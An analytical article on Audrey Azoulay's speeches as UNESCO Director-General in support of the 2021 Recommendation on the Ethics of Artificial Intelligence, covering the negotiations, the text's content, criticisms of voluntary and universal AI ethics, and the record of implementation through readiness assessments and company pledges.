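# Audrey Azoulay's speeches on the ethics of artificial intelligence

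## What is UNESCO's Recommendation, and what was Azoulay's part in it?

Audrey Azoulay, a French civil servant and former minister of culture, was Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, from 15 November 2017 to 15 November 2025. In November 2021, the agency's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation sets out values, principles and policy advice that governments apply voluntarily. UNESCO (2021) announced it as the first global standard on the subject. Azoulay had argued for such a text in speeches since 2019, and after its adoption she urged governments to put it into practice.

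What a speech by a Director-General can achieve depends on the office, and the office is weaker than its title suggests.

### The powers of a Director-General

UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) gives authority to the member states. They meet every two years in the General Conference, where each has one vote, to settle policy and adopt texts. Between meetings, an Executive Board of 58 elected states supervises the programme. The Director-General runs the staff. The Board nominates a candidate for Director-General, the General Conference appoints the Director-General, and nobody may serve more than two four-year terms. Azoulay won the Board's nomination in 2017 on the fifth ballot, by 30 votes to 28, and served both terms.

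The Director-General may attend every meeting of the Conference and the Board but may not vote. They make proposals to both bodies, draft the programme and budget, hire staff and report on the agency's work. They may not take instructions from any government, including their own. The Constitution also bars UNESCO from intervening in matters that fall essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Azoulay could therefore propose a text on AI, pick experts to draft it, call governments together to negotiate it and speak for it in public. Neither she nor anyone else at UNESCO could bind a state to it, because the states chose a non-binding kind of text.

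UNESCO's member states can regulate a question mainly through a convention or a recommendation. A convention is a treaty, which the General Conference adopts by a two-thirds majority and states then ratify. A recommendation needs only a simple majority and no ratification. The 1996 edition of UNESCO's *Rules of Procedure concerning recommendations to Member States and international conventions* defines a recommendation as a text in which the Conference formulates "principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to apply them through legislation or other steps, each according to its own constitutional practice.

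A recommendation does create two duties for member states, though these come from UNESCO's Constitution and not from the recommendation's own provisions. Every member state, even one that disliked the text, must submit it to its competent national authorities within a year of the end of the General Conference session, and must report to UNESCO on what it has done about it. A government that chooses to do nothing about AI ethics is still supposed to report that. The Constitution leaves the timing of reports to the General Conference. Under the 1996 rules, the first reports were due two months before the next ordinary session of the Conference, which would then publish its comments on them. The Constitution sets no penalty for failing to report, although a state that falls far enough behind on its dues can lose its vote.

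### From a study to a vote

When Azoulay presented the finished Recommendation to journalists, she said work on it had begun in 2018, according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of scientific knowledge and technology, did receive a request for a preliminary study of AI ethics in August of that year. The study, which UNESCO published in February 2019, recommended that UNESCO prepare a formal international text. A press release from UNESCO (2019) said the study would go to the Executive Board that April to open the discussion with governments.

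Under UNESCO's rules, a new proposal can then go on the General Conference's agenda only if a preliminary study accompanies it and the Board has examined it at least ninety days ahead. The Conference first decides only whether it wants a text and of what kind. It may not vote on the text itself until its next ordinary session. In November 2019, the Conference chose a recommendation and invited Azoulay to submit a draft in 2021 (40 C/Resolution 37). November 2021 was therefore the earliest date the rules allowed for a vote, and UNESCO met it despite the pandemic.

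In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts, balanced by region, to draft the Recommendation. They worked online for about six weeks and produced a first version, which appears in UNESCO's *Outcome Document* (2020) of 15 May. Consultations followed from June to August. IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia, ran one that covered 17 countries, and Azoulay gave a speech for the centre's official opening in March 2021. The experts revised their draft, and it went to governments in September 2020. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that 48 member states and two observers sent comments, which UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working into the text.

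At the IRCAI opening on 29 March, Azoulay (2021), in *Video address by Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General of UNESCO*, described the draft as "finalized" and ready for discussion by member states, which had hardly begun their work on it. Around 300 participants from 102 member states, along with 49 observers, met online for five days in April and got through only a small part of the text. The United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, was among the observers, so the country with most of the leading AI companies had no vote on the result. To keep to the timetable, the chairman, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, led delegates through twelve more days of informal consultation, totaling more than forty hours, on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. A second formal session, from 21 to 25 June, approved most of the resulting text paragraph by paragraph.

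Some of the disputes were about substance. Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but the other states kept it, in a sentence that also gives consideration to local customs and religious traditions. Delegates who preferred to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had more success. Privacy remained a right in the text, but access to information and being told about algorithmic processing did not. Japan reluctantly accepted the clause against giving AI systems legal personality, arguing that the question might matter later and should stay open.

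Much of the Recommendation's strong language seems to have survived because the text would not bind states. Russia proposed that states should apply it "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought the phrase redundant, which in law it was, but everyone agreed to add it. The rapporteur noted that delegates then resisted weakening the paragraph on the role of business much further, partly because the previous paragraph now made the text's voluntary character explicit. When Russia and Iran wanted the clause on open data to refer to domestic legislation, delegates again answered that the text was non-binding.

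The rapporteur describes Azoulay as the official who appointed the experts and convened the meeting, and traces no clause of the Recommendation to her. Her assistant director-general for social and human sciences and that official's team supported the negotiators day to day. This division of labour is roughly what one would expect from UNESCO's Constitution. It makes her responsible for the project's existence, the choice of drafters and the public case for it, much more than for its wording.

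The adoption clause of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) gives the date as 23 November 2021, the day before the session closed. UNESCO's *Recommandation sur l’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle* (2022), the published French edition, has the same date on its cover. Other accounts can suggest a later date. UNESCO's announcement, dated 25 November 2021, says Azoulay presented the text on "Thursday", which was the 25th, and IPS reported on that press conference on the 26th.

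### What the states adopted

The Recommendation gives no fixed definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would become outdated. It covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", at every stage from research to dismantling. It is addressed mainly to governments, but companies, researchers and users also count as "AI actors" with their own responsibilities. The body of the text sets out values, which are the ideals; principles, which spell out those values; and policy areas, which contain the measures governments should take.

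| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Four values | Human rights and human dignity; flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance |
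| Eleven policy areas | Ethical impact assessment; governance and stewardship; data; development and international cooperation; environment and ecosystems; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

The Recommendation's provisions on the environment show how its values, principles and policy areas connect. Under its values, everyone involved in an AI system should reduce the system's environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. Under the matching principle, sustainability, AI's effects on people, economies and the environment should be assessed continuously, with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as one reference point. In the policy area, governments and businesses should assess direct and indirect effects over a system's whole life, including energy use and the extraction of raw materials for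 the hardware. Governments should also ensure that developers and users favour methods that need less data, energy and other resources. Where the harm to the environment is disproportionate, "AI should not be used".

That last step is surprisingly strict for a consensus document. But the clause gives no figure for what counts as disproportionate and assigns no body to decide. A government that wanted to apply it would have to set the threshold, choose the regulator and pass the law itself. Much of the Recommendation works this way. The Recommendation also acknowledges that its values and principles may conflict in practice, and calls for a case-by-case assessment that respects proportionality and human rights.

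Two tools were meant to help governments close this gap, but UNESCO still had to develop both when the states voted. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is for examining how far a country's laws, institutions and skills allow it to apply the Recommendation. The Recommendation lists many dimensions to assess, from the scientific and economic to the cultural, and treats readiness as changing over time, so a RAM result describes a country at one moment. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is for examining a particular AI system against the Recommendation's values and principles. It should identify benefits as well as risks, with special attention to the rights of marginalised people, labour rights and the environment. Developers should broadly test any system that appears to pose a potential risk to human rights before they put it on the market.

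UNESCO can supply the method for an EIA, but only a state can require its use. The Recommendation also says that governments should make these assessments a legal duty. Their rules should set out how public authorities in particular carry them out, with external review and, where appropriate, publication.

In 2021 Russia objected to both tools, arguing that they should be available only on request and that UNESCO should not evaluate national policy. Many delegations disagreed, and pointed out that the paragraph setting up the tools already referred to "interested Member States", wording that was kept. A government therefore gets a RAM only if it asks for one, so any count of countries that have been through the exercise includes only those that asked.

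### What survives of the speeches

The record of what Azoulay said about AI is uneven. Full scripts exist for speeches of May 2019, March 2021 and October 2024. The March 2021 script, for the IRCAI opening, is four pages long in English. There are two scripts from October 2024. *Discours d’Audrey Azoulay, Directrice générale de l’UNESCO* (Azoulay, 2024) opened the 220th session of the Executive Board on 14 October, and a second *Discours* (2024) is her reply to the member states a day later. Both have the reference number DG/2024/62, so the date is the only safe way to tell them apart.

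The 2021 and 2024 scripts carry the same warning at the top, in two languages: "Check against delivery" in English and *Seul le prononcé fait foi* ("only the words as spoken are authoritative") in French. The scripts are good evidence of what Azoulay and her staff meant her to say, but somewhat weaker evidence of what an audience heard.

Only fragments of her remarks on other occasions are available. Her opening of a conference on AI in March 2019 is available only in quotations, some of them in App Developer Magazine. IPS quoted one full sentence of hers from the press conference of November 2021 and paraphrased the rest. A speech of February 2024 is known from summaries. Her keynote in Bangkok in June 2025 at the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, UNESCO's conference series on the subject, is known from press coverage such as Nation Thailand's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub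 embracing ethical AI balance* (2025), which leads with her compliments to the host country. Reporters choose quotable remarks and UNESCO's press office chooses those useful to UNESCO, so an argument missing from one of these accounts may still have been in the speech.

UNESCO's document library very probably holds more scripts. The address of 29 March 2021 is number 44 in that year's series, so if the numbers run in order, Azoulay's office had issued more than forty texts in under three months, on every subject in UNESCO's remit.

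## How did Azoulay argue for a global text on AI ethics from 2019 to 2021?

In December 2018 Azoulay's case for global work on AI ethics still consisted mostly of questions. In *Towards an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine UN Chronicle (United Nations, 2018), she asked who would program values into machines, who would answer for a fully automated decision, and how people could act freely if a system anticipated and guided their desires. Companies, academies and governments were already calling for ethical frameworks, and she feared a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics if nobody coordinated them. She was tentative about rules, writing that dialogue "could eventually lead" to some key principles if member states agreed.

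Some ten weeks later she was no longer tentative. Opening UNESCO's AI conference in Paris on 4 March 2019, she said the time was "more than ripe" to define ethical principles for AI, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance*, which carries the text of UNESCO's press release. On 7 May she gave her reasons at length to OPTIC, a network that discusses the ethics of technology, in a French talk on rebuilding trust, *(Re)Construire la confiance dans les technologies* (2019). Put in order, the argument runs like this:

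1. AI forces people to decide what kind of society they want, and engineers cannot decide that for them.
2. An AI system reflects the data it learns from and the purposes of the people who make it.
3. Bias, inequality and abuse of power existed before AI, and AI can reproduce and amplify them.
4. Human rights and the UN's 2030 Agenda, the development plan that governments adopted in 2015, supply a standard for judging the results.
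5. AI crosses borders, so a universal body with experience of writing ethical texts on science should write the rules.

### Cars, diagnoses and responsibility

In March she said that the issues AI raises "are not technological" and "concern our own humanity". Taken literally, this is false, since whether a diagnostic system detects tumours reliably is an important technological issue. Her examples in May give the claim a narrower and more defensible meaning. A driverless car may face a choice that could kill someone. An engineer can program the choice but needs a criterion from outside engineering to make it, and someone still has to settle who is liable after the crash.

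The same point applies to Azoulay's medical example, which is a harder case because she granted that some diagnostic systems had proved fast and reliable. Even a very good system sometimes errs, and its accuracy does not determine who is responsible for the error. Azoulay said that responsibility is ultimately "ours", since people give machines this power.

The word "ours" would give a court little help in assigning responsibility. The UNESCO Recommendation goes somewhat further. It says that states should ensure they can always attribute legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and that liability should correspond to each party's role, but it does not divide the blame between the carmaker, the programmer and the owner. It also says that life and death decisions should not, "as a rule", be left to AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with a car that has to swerve before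 its passenger can react. The Recommendation therefore only partly resolves the examples Azoulay used to argue for a global text.

Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019) reports that she had introduced the subject in March with Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, and the idea that robots fascinate people because they make people wonder who they themselves are. She then spoke about jobs that would disappear, and argued that societies should discuss data before its use affects them, and not leave the discussion to technical experts. This is a reporter's paraphrase, but it fits the May script well.

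### Old flaws in new systems

Azoulay told the OPTIC audience that an AI is "nothing other than the project it serves", under conditions its programmers define and with data they provide. Her example was deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, which finds patterns in past examples. She named no particular case, but hiring is one illustration. If an employer has mostly promoted men, a system that learns from the employer's files can pick up that preference and apply it to every new candidate.

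She concluded from this, as fewer speeches about technology do, that the discrimination and abuses of power people fear from AI are "ours", which rules out blaming the machine. This creates a difficulty for her proposal, because if the flaws belong to society, enforcing the laws against discrimination might be enough without a text about AI. Her case needs AI to amplify the flaws as well as copy them. She said that it could, but offered no measurements. Marija Manojlovic of the Global Partnership to End Violence Against Children, who also spoke in March, came closer to a concrete case. According to Digital Watch, she pointed to algorithms that courts increasingly use for important decisions while the underlying data still carries discrimination.

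Because AI's effects depend on its purposes, it can also do good, and much of Azoulay's May talk is about such uses. She mentioned projects to follow biodiversity in tropical forests and to combat domestic violence. UNESCO itself was using drone image analysis against chimpanzee poaching on Mount Nimba in Guinea and for endangered heritage in Mosul, Iraq. She meant these cases to show that a text on ethics should steer AI as well as restrain it. She therefore saw unequal access to AI as a harm in itself. In the United Nations article she had wanted Africa to take part "upstream", in developing AI, and in May she cited programmes that teach girls and young women in African countries to code.

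Azoulay made her most specific remark on gender on 29 March 2021, at the online launch of IRCAI, the first of UNESCO's hundred-odd affiliated centres to deal specifically with AI. Women, she said, "only account for 12% of all researchers in this field". With this figure she turned from the data to the people who build AI systems, whose identity matters if a system carries its makers' purposes. The script gives no source for the number. It shows that AI research excludes women, which is reason enough to act, but her argument also needed evidence that mixed teams build fairer systems, which the number does not provide.

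*The Gender Code* (2025), a comparison of international documents on AI, finds that the Recommendation puts gender at the forefront, unlike the OECD and G20 texts. Under the Recommendation, AI should not widen the wage gap or perpetuate stereotypes, and governments should help women enter AI research, companies and universities.

### The standard and the body to apply it

Azoulay drew on existing international agreements rather than proposing a new moral theory. In May she said that AI should serve the common good "as we have collectively defined it" in the 2030 Agenda, and should respect human rights. She added four principles for the internet that UNESCO's member states had adopted in 2015: human rights, openness, access for all and the involvement of many kinds of participants.

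*A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) makes a similar argument. Agreement on values gets harder as a group becomes larger and more diverse, and the UN has to serve everybody. But governments have already accepted the UN Charter and a number of human rights treaties, so some existing principles only need to be applied to AI. Azoulay answered to 193 governments, and these agreements were close to the only standard she could invoke without taking sides among them.

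The 2030 Agenda suits some of her examples much better than others. Its goals on gender equality and on inequality between countries bear directly on who gains from AI, but none of its goals cover whom a self-driving car should be designed to spare in a crash.

Azoulay argued that UNESCO should write the text because of its universal membership, its remit across science, education and culture, and its more than 25 years of work on the ethics of science. The 2018 article names two results of that work, the declarations on the human genome (1997) and on bioethics (2005), neither of which binds states. She did not say what either had changed in laboratories or in law, so these examples show that UNESCO can get governments to adopt such texts, but not that the texts work. She also told the OPTIC audience that UNESCO can adopt texts *qui engagent ses États membres*, "that commit its member states".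 The French verb can refer to a moral commitment, but a listener could easily have understood a legal one, and the instrument she went on to announce was a recommendation, which is not legally binding.

### From open questions to a "victory"

During the 2020 consultations, Azoulay argued that AI must develop "for us and not against us", as quoted in Russian Mind's *UNESCO takes steps towards ethical development of artificial intelligence*, and stressed that the process was inclusive. UNESCO had consulted experts from 155 countries as well as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. At the IRCAI launch in March 2021, she described a draft that dealt with "social and gender biases sometimes embedded in algorithms". She said it would be the first global standard of its kind if states adopted it.

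At the press conference of 25 November 2021, Azoulay told journalists that many people had thought common ground among 193 states "extremely hard if not impossible" to reach, and she called their agreement an "important victory for multilateralism". In a written statement quoted in UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she said that the world needs rules for AI and that the Recommendation was "a major answer". She added that states were responsible for applying it, and that UNESCO would support them and ask them to report regularly.

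Azoulay's measure of success had changed along with her tone. In 2019 she argued from problems such as accidents, wrong diagnoses and inherited bias. In November 2021 she celebrated the agreement itself, which was natural the day after the General Conference closed, when 193 governments had just agreed. But governments that disagree sharply about surveillance can sign the same text either because some of them have changed their minds or because it requires little of them.

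### Surveillance by the states that agreed

Under the Recommendation, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general conduct or trustworthiness. UN News called the sentence an explicit ban, which overstates it, because the Recommendation is voluntary and the wording is "should not". The sentence also doesn't define either practice.

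Several of the states that adopted the recommendation were carrying out such surveillance at the time. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* cites an October 2021 report that found the governments of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan were using digital technologies to surveil their citizens illegally. It also lists the United Kingdom, whose signals intelligence agency had unlawfully analysed phone, internet and email records. By adopting the recommendation, China agreed for the first time in an international forum to end mass surveillance with AI. It had 16 of the world's 20 most heavily surveilled cities, according to a count in South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

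UNESCO's officials avoided naming any country. Gabriela Ramos, Azoulay's assistant director-general, defended the ban by arguing that these technologies are invasive and infringe human rights. According to Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), a summary of a Politico report, she did not comment on whether China would comply. IPS reported that officials told journalists the negotiations had included "difficult conversations". Azoulay's quoted remarks from that day do not mention surveillance, although in May 2019 she had asked how to stop AI from serving "to oppress".

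China may also have given up less by agreeing than the headlines suggested. In *China’s social credit score*, written for the China research institute MERICS, Brussee argues that the score is "more bogeyman than reality" and that people should worry instead about other, more invasive surveillance, in China and elsewhere. If so, Beijing could renounce social scoring without changing much. Renouncing mass surveillance would be a far larger change, and signing a voluntary text is weak evidence that any government intends to make it.

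The ban could still have some effect even if governments were insincere about it. In the Rathenau Instituut interview *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher and one of the Recommendation's 24 drafters, said that Johannesburg is full of surveillance cameras. She hoped the Recommendation would help more people ask what happens to the footage and insist on an answer. A non-binding text could plausibly matter in this way, but it depends on citizens who can ask safely, and the most heavily surveilled places have the fewest of them.

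### Is voluntary ethics worth having?

At the conference Azoulay opened in March 2019, Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a UN assistant secretary-general, warned that states increasingly preferred non-binding agreements because they were moving from cooperation to competition. "But we cannot rely on everyone to be good," he said, according to Speech Technology Magazine. When journalists raised the same worry about voluntary commitments in November 2021, UNESCO officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. This hardly answers the worry, since a government can recognise that the agreement is needed and still leave it to others to act.

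A better reply is that a treaty might have had weaker language, as the negotiations suggest, or far fewer parties. Nobody can test this, but the possibility means that a non-binding text isn't necessarily worthless.

Companies are a harder problem for Azoulay's argument. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), a paper on university teaching, finds that the Recommendation does not hold industry "meaningfully accountable" or connect ethics education to the technical work of designing systems. If an AI reflects its makers' purposes, as Azoulay said, then its makers are the people rules most need to reach, but UNESCO's text can only advise them.

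Others doubted whether "ethics" was the right term. In April 2021 Global Partners Digital (2021), a group that works on human rights in digital policy, found the draft clear that no measure may breach human rights law but unclear about how "ethics" and "human rights" relate. Azoulay's speeches are also unclear on this. At the IRCAI launch she spoke of AI that respects "our values and our rights", as if the two always agreed. Ruttkamp-Bloem defends the use of "ethics" by arguing that values are not legal norms but should guide how those norms are shaped, and that ethics can adapt faster than international law when a technology changes quickly.

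In a more radical criticism, *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony*, the philosopher Emmanuel Goffi (2021) coined the term "cosm-ethics" for the cosmetic use of ethical language to build trust and promote particular interests. Drawing on Immanuel Kant, he also argued that an act has moral worth only when the agent follows a rule they have freely and rationally chosen, so obeying somebody else's code has no moral worth.

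The Kantian objection is too broad, because it would apply equally to pollution laws, which make rivers cleaner whatever the factory owners' motives. The charge of window dressing is more serious, but Goffi's evidence for it mainly concerns the European Union, whose guidelines on "trustworthy AI" he reads as a strategy for winning markets. He wrote before UNESCO's text was final. Whether the charge is true of the Recommendation depends on what governments did with it after 2021, which readers cannot learn from the speeches.

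### One text for many traditions

Goffi also questions whose ethics the codes contain. Of 84 codes in a survey he cites, 57 came from Western countries, while Africa had no representation outside international organisations. But UNESCO is one of those organisations, and its drafters were balanced by region, so the count is a better argument against the codes of companies and Western governments than against the Recommendation.

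Goffi and Momcilovic (2022), in *Respecting cultural diversity in ethics applied to AI*, criticised UNESCO for promoting universal norms for AI after calling the defence of cultural diversity "an ethical imperative" in 2001. They doubted that universal membership makes for universal ethics, because diplomats tend to conform and the experts may not represent anyone. They also traced the wish to keep humans in control of AI to a Western view that places humanity at the top of nature, which Shinto and Buddhism do not share. This criticism bears most directly on Azoulay's "humanist values". Instead of a universal code, they proposed clusters of like-minded countries, each with its own standards, and a neutral mediator between them modelled on the World Trade Organization.

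But their case for diversity itself rests on the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other texts of universal scope, so they need at least some universal norms. Clusters would also work better for countries that produce AI than for those that import it. *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (van Norren, 2020) also criticizes the universal approach, but it argues that regional rules may not be adequate for Africa when so much of the technology comes from elsewhere.

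Van Norren, who coordinated UNESCO affairs for the Netherlands until 2020, challenged the assumption Azoulay had argued for least, that human rights and the 2030 Agenda already cover everyone's ethics. Ubuntu, an African ethic often put as "I am because we are", starts from the community and favours openness within the group over the individual's right to privacy. African states signed the 2030 Agenda, but Van Norren thinks a framework designed from an African perspective would have looked quite different.

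Ruttkamp-Bloem gave the best reply on record in an interview, though she was defending her own work. She said the drafters drew on Ubuntu and on Latin American and Asian ideas about people and nature to create a new value, first called "living in harmony". In the adopted text it became the value of peaceful, just and interconnected societies, which holds that every human "belongs to a greater whole". The paragraphs on this value do not use the word Ubuntu, but its influence is clear enough. Ubuntu did not influence the privacy principle, which protects individual dignity and autonomy in the usual human rights manner. The Recommendation therefore draws on several traditions for its ideals, but does so much less where those traditions would require different rules.

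Governments outside the West have not treated UNESCO's text as a foreign imposition. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that several countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have adopted its principles, and that Latin American and Caribbean states expressly aligned themselves with them in their Santiago Declaration. This support matters, although a government's endorsement doesn't show that its population agrees. UNESCO also replies that AI business is already concentrated in a few countries and a handful of firms, usually with male-dominated teams. Without a common text, those firms' values would spread by default, and those values are narrower than any that 193 states would write down together.

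*Lost in Translation* (2026) offers some evidence of how universal values work in practice. Participants gave values such as fairness and transparency different meanings depending on the setting, though they did not reject the values themselves. The study lists UNESCO among the bodies that expect shared values to produce agreement. This is a little unfair, since UNESCO's Recommendation calls for assessment in context whenever its principles conflict. But the study also ties the problem to power, specifically to who has the authority to interpret a value. Under the Recommendation, that authority falls mostly to national governments, including those whose surveillance the text is supposed to end.

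## What did she say had been achieved after adoption, and does the record agree?

After the November 2021 vote, Azoulay used her speeches on AI to report progress, giving numbers of countries, companies and trained judges. Most of these figures agree with UNESCO's other publications, but they measure UNESCO's activity. Examples of governments or companies that acted differently as a result are much harder to find.

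UNESCO first had to finish its two tools, the RAM for assessing countries and the EIA for assessing individual systems. It launched both on 13 December 2022 at the first Global Forum, in Prague. Azoulay opened the second forum in Kranj, Slovenia, on 5 February 2024, before more than 600 participants. *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*, a report on the Slovenian government's website, GOV.SI, summarizes her speech in one sentence: people urgently need global cooperation to take an active part in events and not just watch.

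In her 17-page speech to the Executive Board on 14 October 2024, Azoulay spent less than two pages on AI. She began that part with what AI had made possible, such as the discovery of more than 300 ancient ground drawings in Peru, and said that real progress also required an ethical framework that governments apply. She said UNESCO was helping 58 countries, including 22 in Africa and 10 small island states, to assess their capacity to apply one. She also asked the Board's members to comment on a draft text on neurotechnology, for which she took the AI text as the model. The General Conference adopted the neurotechnology text in November 2025, according to For Women in Science's *UNESCO’s 43rd General Conference Sets Global Standards for Technology and Ethics* (2025).

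She made her largest claims in Bangkok on 25 June 2025. According to Nation Thailand, she said that more than 70 countries were applying the RAM, that over 8,000 judges and legal professionals had received training, and that the Recommendation had influenced the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

### From an assessment to a law

UNESCO uses capacity building to turn a voluntary text into national practice. As UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology, a RAM covers five dimensions of a country: its laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and infrastructure. Experts and other interested groups give their views in a national consultation. The results show which laws or institutions are missing, and UNESCO then makes recommendations and offers support that fits those gaps, which should lead to training and legislation.

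Chile was the first country to complete a RAM and publish the report, according to Indice Latam. The work took less than a year. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with the government. More than 300 experts, civil society representatives and members of the public took part in the consultation.

The results, as UNESCO summarised them, were mixed. Chile had very fast internet and ranked 36th of 193 countries for online government services. But access to high-speed fixed networks was 70% in urban areas and 10% in rural ones, and public spending on research was only 0.34% of GDP. Ministries also struggled to coordinate data sharing, and Chile had no policy on AI and the environment, one of the Recommendation's policy areas.

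UNESCO advised Chile to strengthen its data protection and cybersecurity laws and to create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. It also suggested AI strategies for individual municipalities and a working group on AI's effects on culture.

Chile then launched a national AI policy and introduced an AI bill, which needs parliament's approval to become law. UNESCO presented both as following from its work. The timing fits, and this is the clearest case of a government acting after a RAM. But Chile already had an AI policy, and UNESCO wrote its advice partly for an update of it. The assessment may have improved what the government did without prompting it.

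In other countries, the RAM found gaps that a law could do little to close. Internet connectivity in Kenya was 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones. Indonesia spent 0.2% of GDP on research and development and needed nine million more technology workers by 2030. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, compared with a global average of roughly 44%. UNESCO can supply little money and few teachers to these countries, which need both at least as much as they need advice on ethics.

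Senegal's assessment supports the argument about training data that Azoulay made in a 2019 speech, and it provides the kind of evidence the speech lacked. Farming and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions did not work reliably in rural areas or for speakers of local languages.

UNESCO also depends on others to pay for the assessments. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has funded RAMs in three rounds of four, five and six countries. Japan has funded 24, and the European Commission is supporting a project to pilot both the RAM and the EIA in 18. If no country appears twice, these projects cover 57 countries, a large majority of Azoulay's total. The EIA was still being piloted in 2025, and Azoulay's reported country figures all concern the RAM.

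### Started, finished, acted

The number 50 began as a target. When UNESCO published the RAM, ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* reported that many countries as ones UNESCO was going to help. The later figures describe work in progress:

| When | Countries | What they were doing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the RAM | More than 50 | Awaiting UNESCO's support | ITEdgeNews |
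| February 2024 | Around 50 | Taking part in the RAM | GOV.SI |
| October 2024 | 58 | Assessing their capacity with UNESCO's help | Azoulay |
| June 2025 | More than 70 | Applying the RAM | Nation Thailand |
| November 2025 | More than 70 | Carrying out the RAM | UNESCO |

The rise is credible, but it was much slower than the hosts in Kranj expected. GOV.SI wrote that another 150 countries would join "in the near future", but sixteen months later about 20 more had joined. The predicted increase would have brought the total to about 200, which is more than the number of UNESCO members.

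UNESCO has sometimes claimed more progress than Azoulay has. UNESCO's press release from the Kranj forum, *AI Ethics*, said more than 50 countries were "actively engaged" in implementing the Recommendation. In October Azoulay said only that countries were assessing whether they could implement it, which was more accurate.

None of these totals separates countries that have finished the assessment from those that have just begun. Kazakhstan launched its RAM only in May 2026, as AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported. Besides Chile, the countries with finished reports include Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Cambodia, India and El Salvador, and UNESCO has quoted results from Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. That makes at least ten countries with results, and the true number is very likely higher. UNESCO could publish the kind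 of breakdown that the UN's development agency gives for its own, separate country assessments, of which UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 completed and 10 under way.

The November 2025 total is the latest. Khaled El Enany, Azoulay's successor, said in September 2026 that countries were increasingly turning ethical principles into policies and institutions, but his remarks in Qatar News Agency's *Ahead of Forum Kickoff, UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global* (2026) include no figure.

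A government can finish a RAM without acting on it. Cambodia had completed its report and was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws, but it still had no final national AI strategy, according to *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). In India, UNESCO and the government launched the report in February 2026 after consulting more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). That consultation took place before any decision about what to change.

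A finished report can also serve as publicity. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia praised by UNESCO for achievements in artificial intelligence*, which relied on the state press agency, presented the Saudi RAM as praise for a "global benchmark". UNESCO has a reason to be polite to governments because it needs their cooperation to assess them, but Chile's report shows that it can still be fairly frank.

### Eight companies and 8,000 judges

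In Kranj, eight technology companies signed a commitment to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO's press release quotes Azoulay calling on the rest of the industry to follow these "first eight companies". The signatories promised due diligence, which meant looking for harmful effects of their AI and preventing, reducing or remedying them in good time. The agreement treats testing before release as essential. It also calls for developing ways to assess and reduce risks after release, because systems already on the market change quickly. This second promise is weaker, since companies and others still had to work out the methods.

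According to the press release, the agreement "compels" the companies to play their part in guaranteeing human rights. That word is too strong for a letter of commitment, and the release mentions no deadline, inspection or penalty. It also describes the signing as the first time companies had engaged with the UN in this area. UNESCO had consulted some of the largest companies on the draft in 2020, but companies had not previously signed a commitment.

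UNESCO had also set up a Business Council, chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica, whose tasks include helping to design the EIA. There is good reason to involve developers, since they know their systems best. But it also means that companies are helping to write the test for their own products, so the external review called for in the Recommendation becomes more important.

It is unclear whether the eight Kranj signatories kept their word. UNESCO's own research with the Thomson Reuters Foundation is discouraging about companies in general. The UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice* says that 44% of the 3,000 companies studied reported an AI strategy, but only one in ten had publicly committed to any AI governance framework. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* says that 31% claimed to train their staff in AI and 12% offered structured training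 with comprehensive coverage. The study also found that companies were sidelining human rights and environmental effects when they managed AI risks.

The figure of 8,000 judges and legal professionals comes from the report of the Bangkok speech. It is easy to confuse with a larger figure from October 2024, when Azoulay told the Board that UNESCO had trained over 36,000 judges and prosecutors since 2013. The larger figure is for a different programme, on freedom of expression.

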